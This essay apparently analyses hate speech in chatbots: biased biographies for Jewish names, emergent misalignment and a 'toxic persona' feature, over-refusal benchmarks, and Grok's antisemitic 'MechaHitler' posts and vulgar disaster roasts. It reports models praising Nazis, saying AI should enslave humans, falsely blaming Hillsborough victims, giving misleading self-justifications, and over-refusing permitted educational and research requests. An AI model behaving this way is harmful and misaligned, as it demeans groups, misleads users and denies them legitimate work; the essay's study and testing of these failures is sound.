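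Two of the biographies, both of 52-year-old men, show how this works. The man with a Jewish name is an ambitious financial analyst who struggles with the personal toll of success. The other is stubborn and cynical but brings history to life and supports those around him. Neither text is offensive, and a judge comparing replies would have no reason to mark either down, because the pattern appears only across many biographies.

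The researchers asked the models which fictional characters fitted the two profiles. The models matched the Jewish profile with characters such as Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, and Hannibal Lecter, and the other profile with Charlie Brown and Marge Simpson. Gilead and Gutman connect the first group with the old image of the Jew as a puppet master. They also asked three models which social groups people associate with those characters' traits, and all three named Jews. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers had told the models that the study was about prejudice, which makes the answer easy to guess.

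The ratings are stronger evidence. The raters never saw the names, so the difference must lie in the biographies themselves. The experiment therefore shows only that the models write different lives for people with Jewish names. Tel Aviv University quotes Gilead as saying that models may also be inclined to judge Jewish individuals by these tropes. To test that, researchers would have to keep one biography fixed and change only the name. This matters to an employer who uses a chatbot to sort job applications, because the chatbot would be judging applicants' existing histories rather than inventing them.

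Developers can look for the same pattern in their own models by requesting many stories with only the names swapped and comparing the jobs and traits. They could then train the model on the whole set, rewarding it when the jobs and traits are similar across groups. A policy against insults or a filter that reads one reply at a time won't catch this problem.

### When narrow training spreads

Further training can also damage a well-behaved model. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit research group Truthful AI and his colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o and other models on a narrow programming task, using examples that contained nothing about Nazis, Jews or politics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the models then praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice in reply to ordinary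 questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger one. The unmodified model almost never did. These rates cover every kind of malicious answer, so the share that praised Nazis must be lower. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the researchers asked for code.

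One possible explanation is that the training had removed the model's refusals. To check this, the researchers compared their models with others that had been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained on the programming task gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as what the model wished for, much more often than the comparison models, so their hostility was not just compliance with harmful requests.

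Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and found the same effect when they trained models on poor answers in other narrow fields. Training on correct answers in those fields didn't cause it, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the effect. Safety training gave little protection when the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning. A safety-trained model became about as misaligned as one trained only to be helpful.

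OpenAI's researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after the fine-tuning and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it improved the behavior of the models damaged by the fine-tuning. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the text that activates the pattern most consists of quotations from morally dubious characters. One of the main examples, which OpenAI labels "Nazi war criminal", is a transcript of German airmen joking about an attack on civilians.

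The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including cruel ones. If the new examples resemble what a bad character would write, the easiest way for training to fit them is to strengthen that character, which also brings out the rest of its behaviour. The hidden reasoning of some models in the study included references to a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. This is relevant to developers who deliberately give a chatbot an edgy persona, although instructing a model to be edgy is not the same as fine-tuning it.

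Later work supports this account. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models into misalignment strengthened their features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. By adjusting single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in previously well-behaved models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misaligned answers appear across a broad range of questions, but more often on some than others. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

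The damage can be easy to repair. In OpenAI's experiment, training on about 120 examples of correct code brought the rate of malicious answers back to roughly zero, and training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues caution that this applies to this kind of misalignment, not to every bad behaviour.

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for tax advice or customer service should therefore repeat its hate-speech tests after each round of training, even though the new material has nothing to do with hate. Wang and colleagues also propose monitoring the toxic-persona pattern as an early warning, because in their experiments it grew stronger before the ordinary test detected any malicious answers. This monitoring requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model has to rely on testing its answers.

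### Refusing too much

Training a model to refuse hateful requests can also make it refuse safe ones. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of this over-refusal. It has 250 safe requests that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe request asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Others ask about historical events, or about discrimination against an invented group. Without the unsafe requests, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

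The researchers sorted the replies into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe requests. The researchers attributed much of the problem to models reacting to single words, such as "kill", regardless of the rest of the sentence.

That figure is from 2023, and developers have since trained models specifically to avoid such mistakes. Still, *FalseReject* (2025), which collected 16,000 harmless requests that look harmful, in 44 categories, found that over-refusal persisted among 29 leading models of the time. Fine-tuning on its examples substantially reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe overall. XSTest's requests are short, and often a single word makes them look harmful, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model will correctly handle a teacher's long request that includes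 a whole page of Nazi propaganda.

Teaching about the Holocaust requires working with hateful material. A teacher may want to show how a Nazi children's book depicted Jews, or prepare answers to the claims of Holocaust deniers. If the chatbot refuses, the teacher loses some time, but a student who asked the same question may search the web and land on a denial site.

For *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) put 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, including the Holocaust, to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard in September 2023. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and got 666 replies. Bard did not answer some questions, which the researchers attribute to its safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter raised a false alarm. The researchers asked each question only once, although a chatbot's answers vary,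 and Google and Microsoft have since replaced Bard and Bing Chat.

Accuracy was also a problem. Even the best combination of chatbot and language gave fully accurate answers to only about half of the questions. When asked how many Jews the Nazis murdered at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, while the established figure is around 33,000. Such vagueness is harmful because Holocaust deniers exploit uncertainty about the numbers.

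Makhortykh and colleagues also recorded moralising phrases, such as calling an event a "dark chapter in history", which they attribute partly to safety training. They worry that a chatbot which condemns some atrocities and describes others neutrally ranks victims in a way nobody chose. In a lesson, the date, place, perpetrators and death toll are more useful than a stock phrase.

Refusals can also obstruct people who work against hate. A moderator may paste in a post full of altered letters and ask what it means, and a researcher may want a model to label thousands of antisemitic messages, as Wiedemann and Wehrend did. If the model refuses to label the most explicit messages, the researcher will undercount them. A developer can test for this with pairs of requests about the same hateful passage, one to explain or classify it and one to write more like it. The model should fulfill the first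 request and decline the second, and the developer should count a failure on either as an error.

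## Choosing how edgy the chatbot may be

Over-refusal annoys users, and some developers respond by selling a chatbot that is rude, blunt or willing to offend. Whether such a chatbot also produces hate speech depends on which limits the developer loosens. Edginess consists of at least five settings, which a developer can adjust separately in the system prompt or in training.

### Five settings

Restrictions on profanity are the easiest to loosen. A chatbot can swear about a late train without demeaning anyone, and antisemitic text need not contain swear words, so lifting a ban on profanity removes little protection against hate.

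Insults are also fairly safe when users ask for harsh jokes about themselves or their own work. They are riskier when users ask for insults about someone else, who has not agreed to it, and riskier still when the chatbot posts them in public.

Political bluntness means being willing to give a plain verdict on a politician, a company or a policy. The verdict can be severe without being hateful. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 in which Grok publicly criticised Musk, its owner, for associating on X with a man the article calls a Nazi. That reply attacked Musk's conduct. Bluntness becomes hate when the chatbot condemns a whole people, for example by naming Jews when a user asks who is to blame for a bank failure.

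Willingness to offend groups is much harder to separate from hate. An instruction not to worry about offending groups doesn't distinguish bankers or football supporters from Muslims. The instructions behind Grok's posts of July 2025 included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. A developer who loosens this setting needs an explicit exception for protected traits that covers tropes and coded language as well as slurs.

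Imitating the user's tone is the most dangerous of the five, because it lets users set the chatbot's limits. Migliarini and colleagues found many of Grok's toxic replies in conversations where it copied the user's tone. A developer can still let the model pick up a user's slang, sentence length and swearing, while its instructions forbid it to pick up contempt for a group.

A persona often changes several settings at once. Jiangren, a website that reproduces system prompts, has a copy of the instructions for Grok's "Unhinged Comedian" persona. They tell the model to swear heavily and to offer controversial opinions that shock people, so someone who wants only a foul-mouthed comedian gets the opinions too.

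### The case for a looser chatbot, and the replies

Humour was part of Grok's appeal from its launch in 2023, when Musk said that it "loves sarcasm" and would answer questions with "a little humour", according to The Currency's *Hey Grok, put bullet holes in her face*. Many people find it tiresome when a chatbot lectures them, and even Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, counts unrequested moralising as a failure. Some users want far more than jokes. The headline of Novak (2026), *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, comes from a consumer complaint about Grok that Gizmodo obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission.

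Musk's main argument concerns political bias. Dodds's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* describes how he presented Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots captured by what he calls "the woke mind virus". He has also said that Grok is a "maximally truth-seeking AI" because it has fewer guardrails than its competitors, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025).

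The suspicion of bias is reasonable, since the people who judge replies during training have political views of their own. But a rude chatbot can be as biased as a polite one. In February 2025, the month Musk's company released Grok 3, users discovered an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from claims that they spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a senior engineer at xAI, said publicly that the company had reverted it immediately and that Musk was not involved. Outsiders could catch that bias because they could read the instructions, and fewer limits on insults would not have revealed it.

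Another argument for allowing edgy output is free expression. In March 2026, Musk said of Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. On this view, adults may watch films full of violence and bigotry, so a company should not protect them from a chatbot. The comparison works well for swearing and sex but less well for hate. When a character in a film says something racist, the audience can see how the film portrays him, whereas a reply on X has no story around it.

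Opponents of edgy chatbots worry most about people who never chose to use one, such as a Muslim or a bereaved parent who comes across offensive output in a public thread. Unlike an adult who switches on an offensive mode, they don't expect it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* adds that people online often fail to distinguish edgy humour from abuse, so a model trained on internet text may not distinguish them either.

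Defenders of edgy chatbots can answer that the same reasoning would ban most stand-up comedy, and that a few companies should not decide which jokes about religion a billion people may hear. This objection is serious for a chatbot that refuses all jokes about religion, but weaker for one that mocks doctrines and won't call believers vermin, because users lose very little and can still write the insult themselves.

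These arguments support different changes. Dislike of preaching is a reason to train the chatbot not to lecture, demand for humour is a reason to allow swearing and consensual insults, and suspicion of bias is a reason to publish the chatbot's instructions and test it for political bias. Only the free-expression argument supports removing the limits on hate, and only if it allows no exceptions. Few companies accept it in that form.

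### Grok's persona and modes

xAI has offered edginess both as Grok's general character and as optional modes. With Grok 3 came an "Unhinged Mode", whose responses the company's own FAQ page called "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". An optional mode with a clear warning is a sensible design for private use. The FAQ wording, however, covers every kind of offence, so a user cannot tell whether the mode permits swearing, racism or both.

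Later in 2025, Grok's website accidentally exposed the instructions for a range of personas, including a doctor, a therapist and a romantic companion. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that one persona was a "crazy conspiracist" instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. The instruction doesn't mention Jews, but the best-known version of that story is antisemitic, and a model told to elaborate on a secret cabal has plenty of antisemitic text to draw on from its training. A ban on slurs won't keep a persona away from antisemitism if it has to persuade people that hidden rulers control the world. A developer who wants a comic conspiracist could give it an absurd but harmless theory instead.

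According to former employees interviewed by The Washington Post, commercial pressure also shaped the product. Dodds, summarising the investigation, writes that from about May 2025 Musk spent long hours at xAI's offices pressing staff to increase user engagement, and told engineers to emphasise sexual features. Some employees had to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with offensive or disturbing content. Sexual content is distinct from hate, but one image can contain both. Ashley St. Clair, a former partner of Musk, has sued xAI over images of her that she describes as both sexualised and antisemitic.

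By February 2026, Grok's instructions seem to have treated offensiveness and hate separately. elifuzz's *grok* (2026), an unofficial collection of system prompts, includes a version dated February 17 that gives the model "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". The same prompt tells it not to substantiate "slurs or tropes targeting any group", or even to "steelman" them (make the best possible case for them), and not to assign broad positive or negative value to groups of people. If the copy is accurate, xAI had written down roughly the distinction an edgy chatbot needs. The weakness is that the permission is short and absolute, while the model has to work out for itself that a vulgar joke about a religion may be a trope.

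When SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it listed "Spicy" Imagine Mode and "Unhinged" Voice Mode among its business risks, with possible consequences including lawsuits, regulatory action and lost advertising. The filing also warned that the modes could produce harassing, abusive or discriminatory content, according to Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. The warning shows that the company foresaw this possibility, but it isn't an admission that the modes are hateful, because companies have to disclose risks in such filings.

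### How other developers loosen the tone

OpenAI and Anthropic also let users make their chatbots ruder. OpenAI's Model Spec treats avoiding swearing as a default that a user can override implicitly, for instance by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Users can also switch off the ban on gratuitous abuse, as the example of the balding professor showed, but not the ban on hateful content.

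Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude for crude language or blunt, harsh feedback. Neither Anthropic's usage policy nor Google's lists a persona as an exception to its ban on hate.

| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic | Grok (unofficial copy, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Off by default; users can turn it on | Off by default; users can turn it on | No restriction |
| Harsh remarks on request | Allowed when the user wants them | Allowed as blunt feedback | No restriction on offensive content |
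| Hate against groups | Forbidden, with no override | Forbidden by the usage policy | Model may not support slurs or tropes |

The three companies' written policies on hate differ less than their reputations suggest. The companies differ more in their chatbots' default tone. ChatGPT and Claude are polite unless a user asks for another tone, whereas TechRadar describes Grok as marketed with "no sense of propriety". Grok also posts in public, so when a user asks it to be rude, everyone in the thread sees the reply.

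### The vulgar roasts of March 2026

In early March 2026, X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about people, clubs and religions, and urging it not to hold back. On March 8, Sky News published an analysis of the chatbot's public replies, which found profanity-filled attacks on Islam and Hinduism that included racist abuse (Harris, 2026, *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*). Sky News gave examples but no count, so its analysis doesn't show how often Grok wrote such replies.

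Other users wanted insults about football clubs, and Grok answered several of them with disasters in which people had died.

- **Hillsborough, 1989.** Grok blamed Liverpool supporters for the crush that led to 97 deaths, and insulted the city. Police had made the same accusation at the time. Families campaigned against it for decades, and in April 2016 new inquests returned verdicts of unlawful killing.
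- **Munich, 1958.** Grok made vulgar remarks about the air crash that killed 23 people, eight of them Manchester United players.
- **Ibrox, 1971.** An account with Celtic branding asked for vulgarity about Rangers, the club's Glasgow rival, and Grok blamed Rangers for the stadium disaster.
- **Diogo Jota.** Grok mocked the Liverpool forward, who died in a car crash in 2025 together with his brother.

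Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X, according to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and said the country's online safety law covers chatbots whose output users can share. X deleted the posts that Sky News had flagged, and Sports Illustrated's *'Sickening, Irresponsible'* credits the two clubs with getting posts about them removed.

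People also complained to Grok itself, and it defended the posts. In reply to one complaint about Hillsborough, it wrote that the post was not hate speech under British law because "Football club fans aren't protected." When someone then mentioned that prosecutors were pursuing fans who mock the disaster in chants, Grok called its post an "exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter". Elliott reports the same exchange in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*. Meanwhile, Musk posted on March 7: "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe."

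Two days later, Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, gave a different response before the House of Commons foreign affairs committee, whose chair asked him about the Hillsborough posts. He said that there had been "some unacceptable responses", that X had acted on them under its policies, and that engineers were investigating how to prevent a repeat. Sky News' *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (2026) does not report him defending the posts by pointing to what users had requested.

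As of March 8, X had not announced any change to Grok's safeguards. Grok was not replying to some requests for vulgar comments, so Harris suggested that the company might have blocked certain words. If so, the fix was weak, because users could get around it with synonyms and it would also block harmless requests, such as one for a vulgar poem about the user's own cooking.

### Does the user's request excuse the reply?

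Grok's defence is partly true. The users picked the targets and asked for cruelty, and in one case the request itself was abusive. Ilsley's *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts* reports a prompt that called Jota his brother's killer, and whoever wrote that prompt is to blame for the accusation.

The Munich post is harder to excuse. According to TechRadar, a user asked for a vulgar attack on Manchester United, and the model brought up the air crash on its own. A comedian hired to insult a football club would still be responsible for choosing to joke about its dead players.

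The claim about Hillsborough is also false. Musk defends Grok as a truthful chatbot, and a truthful chatbot should not blame the victims of a disaster for causing it, even if the user wants banter. In a roast, readers would recognise a joke that Liverpool's goalkeeper is made of butter as exaggeration. But the police account of Hillsborough misled people for years, and a reader who half remembers it could take the post as confirmation.

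Consent can justify mocking a user who asks for it, but one user cannot consent on behalf of the Hillsborough families or Hindus, who were hurt by mockery they did not request.

Grok's explanations in defence of its output are more output from the same model, and they do not bind xAI. Defector's *Who's Responsible For Elon Musk's Idiot Chatbot*, on Grok's sexualised images in January 2026, compared such explanations to a cinema showing illegal films and then putting up an apology in the voice of the screen, which nobody would accept from the cinema's owners.

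During that earlier scandal, Musk said the company would punish people who misused the chatbot (The Nation, 2026). *Grok stories*, by Masnick and Bode, reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026 over images Grok had made, while other people were suing xAI over the same kind of image. Holding users responsible is justified, and police have arrested some of them, but this doesn't reduce the company's own responsibility. The developer controls the persona, training and filters for every request, while a user controls only their own. Once a trend is public, the developer can also foresee more requests of the same kind. GOAL's *'Sickening'* describes the football posts as "alarmingly easy to create" with simple commands, so users needed little skill to get past whatever safeguards existed.

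### Two roasts under three persona rules

Suppose one user asks for a vulgar roast of a football club and another asks for a vulgar roast of a religion. The developer is considering three rules for the persona. The table shows the replies to expect from a model that follows each rule closely.

| Persona rule | Football club | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| Match the user's tone and hold nothing back | Swearing about the team, and possibly jokes about a fatal disaster | Mockery of the doctrines, and possibly abuse of the believers |
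| Swear and insult freely, but never demean people for a protected trait | The disaster jokes are still possible, because supporters of a club are not a protected group | Jokes about doctrines, rituals and clergy, with nothing about what believers are like |
| The same, and never mock victims of real tragedies or make false accusations | Swearing about the defence, the expensive signings and the empty seats | As in the row above, with no jokes about massacres of believers |

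Under the first rule, the outcome depends on the user and on what the model associates with the target. The resulting behaviour resembles what people saw in March 2026.

The second rule gives the developer a proper policy on hate speech, but it would not have prevented the scandal over Hillsborough. Grok correctly replied that the legal category of hate speech does not cover attacks on football fans. A chatbot's replies can be cruel, false and damaging to its maker without being hate speech in the legal sense, so an edgy persona needs limits beyond the hate-speech policy.

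The third rule still leaves plenty to joke about. The chatbot could write that the back four defend like strangers waiting for different buses, with as many swear words as the user likes. It could joke about the religion by complaining about long sermons or the small print in the dietary rules. If the user asks for a joke about a disaster, the chatbot can write the rest of the roast and say in one sentence what it left out.

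For Judaism, the rule needs examples as well as principles, because Jews are a people as well as a religious community. A joke about rabbis who have argued over one sentence for 900 years concerns a religious practice, and many Jews tell it themselves. A joke about Jews and money uses an antisemitic trope, even if it sounds affectionate. The developer should include both in the training examples, then run the same request for several religions and compare the results. If the jokes are harsh about Islam and gentle about Christianity, or the reverse, critics will have good reason to suspect bias.

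### xAI's safety staff

Such rules need staff to write them, test them and notice when a new trend defeats them. In February 2026, The Washington Post reported that xAI's safety team, which was supposed to prevent serious harm to users, had only two or three members for most of 2025. According to Dodds, the Post relied on at least seven anonymous former employees of X and xAI, internal documents and people familiar with Musk's thinking. Knobloch writes in *Media report*, another summary of the Post's article, that competitors such as OpenAI employ several dozen people in this area. Musk, X and xAI did not answer the newspaper's questions.

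*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) compares the number of safety employees with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025. That is one safety employee for every 28 to 42 million users. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value".

The head count is good evidence that safety was a low priority, but weaker evidence that understaffing caused the chatbot's failures. It covers only one team, and X had its own safety staff, who reportedly warned managers about sexual images. The Post's investigation dealt mainly with those images, and nobody has shown that a larger team would have caught the vulgar roasts before users did. Still, two or three people could hardly have tested several personas, an image generator and a public bot in many languages.

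Other former employees have made broader accusations. One told The Verge anonymously that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in the chatbot or the image model, and that Musk wanted a "more unhinged" model because he regards safety as a form of censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* repeats the interview. The claim about Musk's motives is one person's interpretation, and the February 2026 prompt, which includes a rule against tropes, suggests that "zero" is an exaggeration. In a June 2026 lawsuit, former engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

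The company also lost Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led its research and safety work. He announced his departure in February 2026 and thanked Musk (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). Musk attributed some of that winter's departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. According to a post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, Musk's reply about the lack of a safety department was that safety is everyone's job.

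That arrangement can work if engineers have the time to test for harm and the authority to delay a release. Kim's allegation, if true, suggests that at least one engineer lacked that authority. After the image scandal, xAI advertised new safety positions. The vulgar roasts came about a month after the Post's article, probably too soon for anyone hired for those positions to have made much difference.

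## Changing a live chatbot's instructions: Grok in July 2025

A developer can spend months training a model to refuse hateful requests, then weaken the effect of that training in an evening by editing the model's instructions, known as the system prompt. The probability of a given reply depends on the parameters set in training, the instructions and the conversation so far. Good training makes hateful replies improbable under the instructions the developer expected to use. Different instructions may make the same replies far more probable, even though the parameters haven't changed.

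The New York Times tested Grok's political answers at several points in 2025. According to The Decoder, by July 11 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly through short edits to the prompt. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The test covered politics, not hate speech, but it suggests that instructions can conflict with a chatbot's training and sometimes fail to override it. How much hate speech a chatbot produces after a careless edit depends partly on how well its training suppressed such speech.

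### From May to the apology

Two incidents earlier in 2025 involved unreviewed prompt changes. In February, an xAI employee added the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the engineer Igor Babuschkin as saying that the employee did this "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In mid-May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated threads. It also told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes.

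On May 15, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Czopek reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. xAI blamed the same change for the Holocaust reply, according to a letter that members of the U.S. Senate (2025) and the House of Representatives sent to Musk in July. It is less clear why an instruction about one political topic would produce doubts about another. Grok's instructions from around that time also told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, which may have contributed to the reply.

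In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. He asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included plain falsehoods, such as a claim that second-hand smoke doesn't exist. The following month went like this:

- On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".
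- By the evening of Sunday, July 6, xAI had edited the public system prompt, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025). (Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that it happened on Monday.) The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.
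- On July 7, at about 11 pm Pacific time, xAI released the code update that it later blamed.
- On July 8, Grok posted its insinuations about Jewish surnames, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Lawmakers counted more than 100 repetitions of one neo-Nazi trope within an hour. About 16 hours after the update, at roughly 3 pm Pacific, xAI stopped the bot's written replies. It also began deleting posts.
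- On July 9, Musk made his remark that Grok had been too compliant. That night he launched Grok 4, a new model whose release he had planned before the incident.
- Late on July 11 in California, which was already Saturday, July 12, further east, xAI published its apology and explanation.

### How three old lines could change the replies

xAI attributed the posts to "an update to an upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the text reaches the model. The update added a block of deprecated instructions, which xAI had retired but not removed from its software. The model therefore received lines that nobody at the company, by its own account, meant it to have. These lines carried a developer's authority, and a model has no way to tell that an instruction is out of date.

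To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, which means removing a line, running the same requests again and comparing the replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full block produces 30 hateful replies in 1,000 runs, and that deleting one line cuts this to four. That line would matter a great deal, though perhaps only in combination with another. In its statement, xAI named three lines but gave no such figures. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines. The first was the line about offending people who are politically correct, which also included the instruction to "tell it like it is". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to answer "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

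These lines would produce friendly banter in a thread about a football match, but the best-known thread of July 8 began after a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name had gloated over the deaths of children in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. A user then asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot, according to Maginative (2025).

Because the thread is furious, the line about tone first makes a calm answer ("I can't identify her") less likely and an angry one more likely. The line about sounding human then makes the model write less like an assistant and more like other people on X. That line also forbids repetition, so the reply has to contain something new. The model's training data includes what some people write under posts by someone with a Jewish surname. Training not to insult groups would normally keep such comments out of the reply, but the line about causing offence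 weakens its effect. Grok gave the troll's name and added the antisemitic catchphrase about surnames.

This is a reconstruction, and xAI described the effects more briefly. xAI said the lines had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread and to set aside its "core values" to engage users.

Grok's insinuation became part of the thread, so when a user asked what the phrase meant, the model had to match a conversation that contained its own antisemitic remark. CBS News reports that several users told Grok it had misidentified the woman and seemed to be taking information from far-right troll accounts. Grok admitted the mistake more than once but went on making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Its admissions did not remove the earlier remarks from the context, and the instructions remained in force.

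### Does xAI's explanation hold?

This explanation has considerable support. The worst posts appeared within a day of the update. The blogger thezvi wrote in *No, Grok, No* on July 9 that, by all reports, the public bot had misbehaved and the private version of Grok had not. In an August letter to House members, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said it was in the software that connects Grok to X. She wrote that the company had not changed the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, according to Jewish Insider.

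The claim that Grok was echoing extremists is the weak part. The historian Angus Johnston objected that extremist users had not prompted some of the posts, and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The flood thread supports both accounts. The troll's message was vicious, but its targets were white children, so Grok can't have copied the antisemitism from it, and the user had asked only who the woman was. In another exchange that day, a user asked whether any individuals control the government, a question that invites a conspiracy theory but doesn't name Jews. *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed* (Zahn, 2025) reports that Grok answered by pointing to a group that makes up 2% of the population, a transparent reference to Jews.

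Screenshots are imperfect evidence on this point. Thezvi warns that users can put invisible instructions in messages to Grok, so a reply that looks spontaneous may have been prompted. This could explain a few posts, but it is a poor explanation for more than 100 repetitions in an hour, since nobody has shown that so many users were hiding text.

Johnston's objection shows that the echo theory can't fully explain the posts, but the old instructions could still have caused them. An instruction to be engaging and fearless could lead a model to produce hateful material of its own as well as repeat it. xAI mentioned both effects in its technical account but put most of the emphasis on repetition, which places the source of the hate in other people's posts.

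The July 7 code cannot have caused a reply that Grok gave on Sunday, July 6, more than a day before the update. A user had asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok replied that Jewish executives had founded the major studios, still dominated them and influenced their content. The Forward dates the reply to that Sunday, and The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* traces the exchange to a report published the same day. The public prompt edit might have caused the reply, if xAI made it before the exchange, and so might something in the update that Musk announced on July 4. Sycophancy is also possible, because the question suggested the answer.

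Thezvi doubted that the line about politically incorrect claims could have caused the July 8 posts by itself, and was confident that adding it to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had a similar effect. This was an untested guess from experience, made before xAI disclosed the deprecated lines, which are much more provocative than the public one. More important, the same article cites a user who had compared versions of the prompt and said that a larger edit, two days earlier, had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web search results. If so, xAI removed some protection against hostile threads shortly before it added instructions to imitate them.

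Others suspected the model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4 and that fixing it would require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Lim's letter contradicts this. The private version's good behaviour would also fit Ringer's theory if that version was still running the old model. But Grok 4 went public the next night, and the faults xAI acknowledged in it over the following week were much narrower, which counts somewhat against Ringer's theory.

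Members of the House put a broader version of the objection to Musk. They asked why the fault shouldn't be traced to Grok's training data and parameters if it readily produces Nazi ideology once certain filters are gone. Musk partly agreed. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His explanation and xAI's can both be true, since the instructions may have triggered the posts while the model's original training supplied the content and its later training failed to suppress it. Lim's statement that the model "remained unaffected throughout" means only that nobody changed it, so the model could still have been at fault.

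Musk's remark about compliance fits only half of the evidence. Grok did agree with users who pressed it, and the instruction to match their tone would make that worse. But in the flood thread, it gave the user something worse than they had asked for. If Grok was too compliant there, it was with its developer's instructions. Excessive agreement with users calls for training against sycophancy, while stray instructions call for better control over releases.

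Outsiders can establish the wording of the public prompt, its edits, the content of many posts and roughly when Grok wrote them. The line about offending people does not appear in the published prompts. This fits xAI's account, in which old code added the line separately, but it also means that nobody outside the company can confirm the line was there. Only xAI could know exactly what text the model received, which version was running, what the ablations showed, and whether anyone reviewed or tested the update. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing the complete input behind a few of the disputed replies.

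Grok's own explanations of the episode are not reliable evidence of its cause, because the model has no access to the company's release records. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that during the episode Grok wrote that Musk's recent changes had turned down its "woke filters", and later that its use of the MechaHitler name was "pure satire". At about 6 pm Eastern, it attributed its behavior to "an earlier model iteration".

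### The repairs and the search problem in Grok 4

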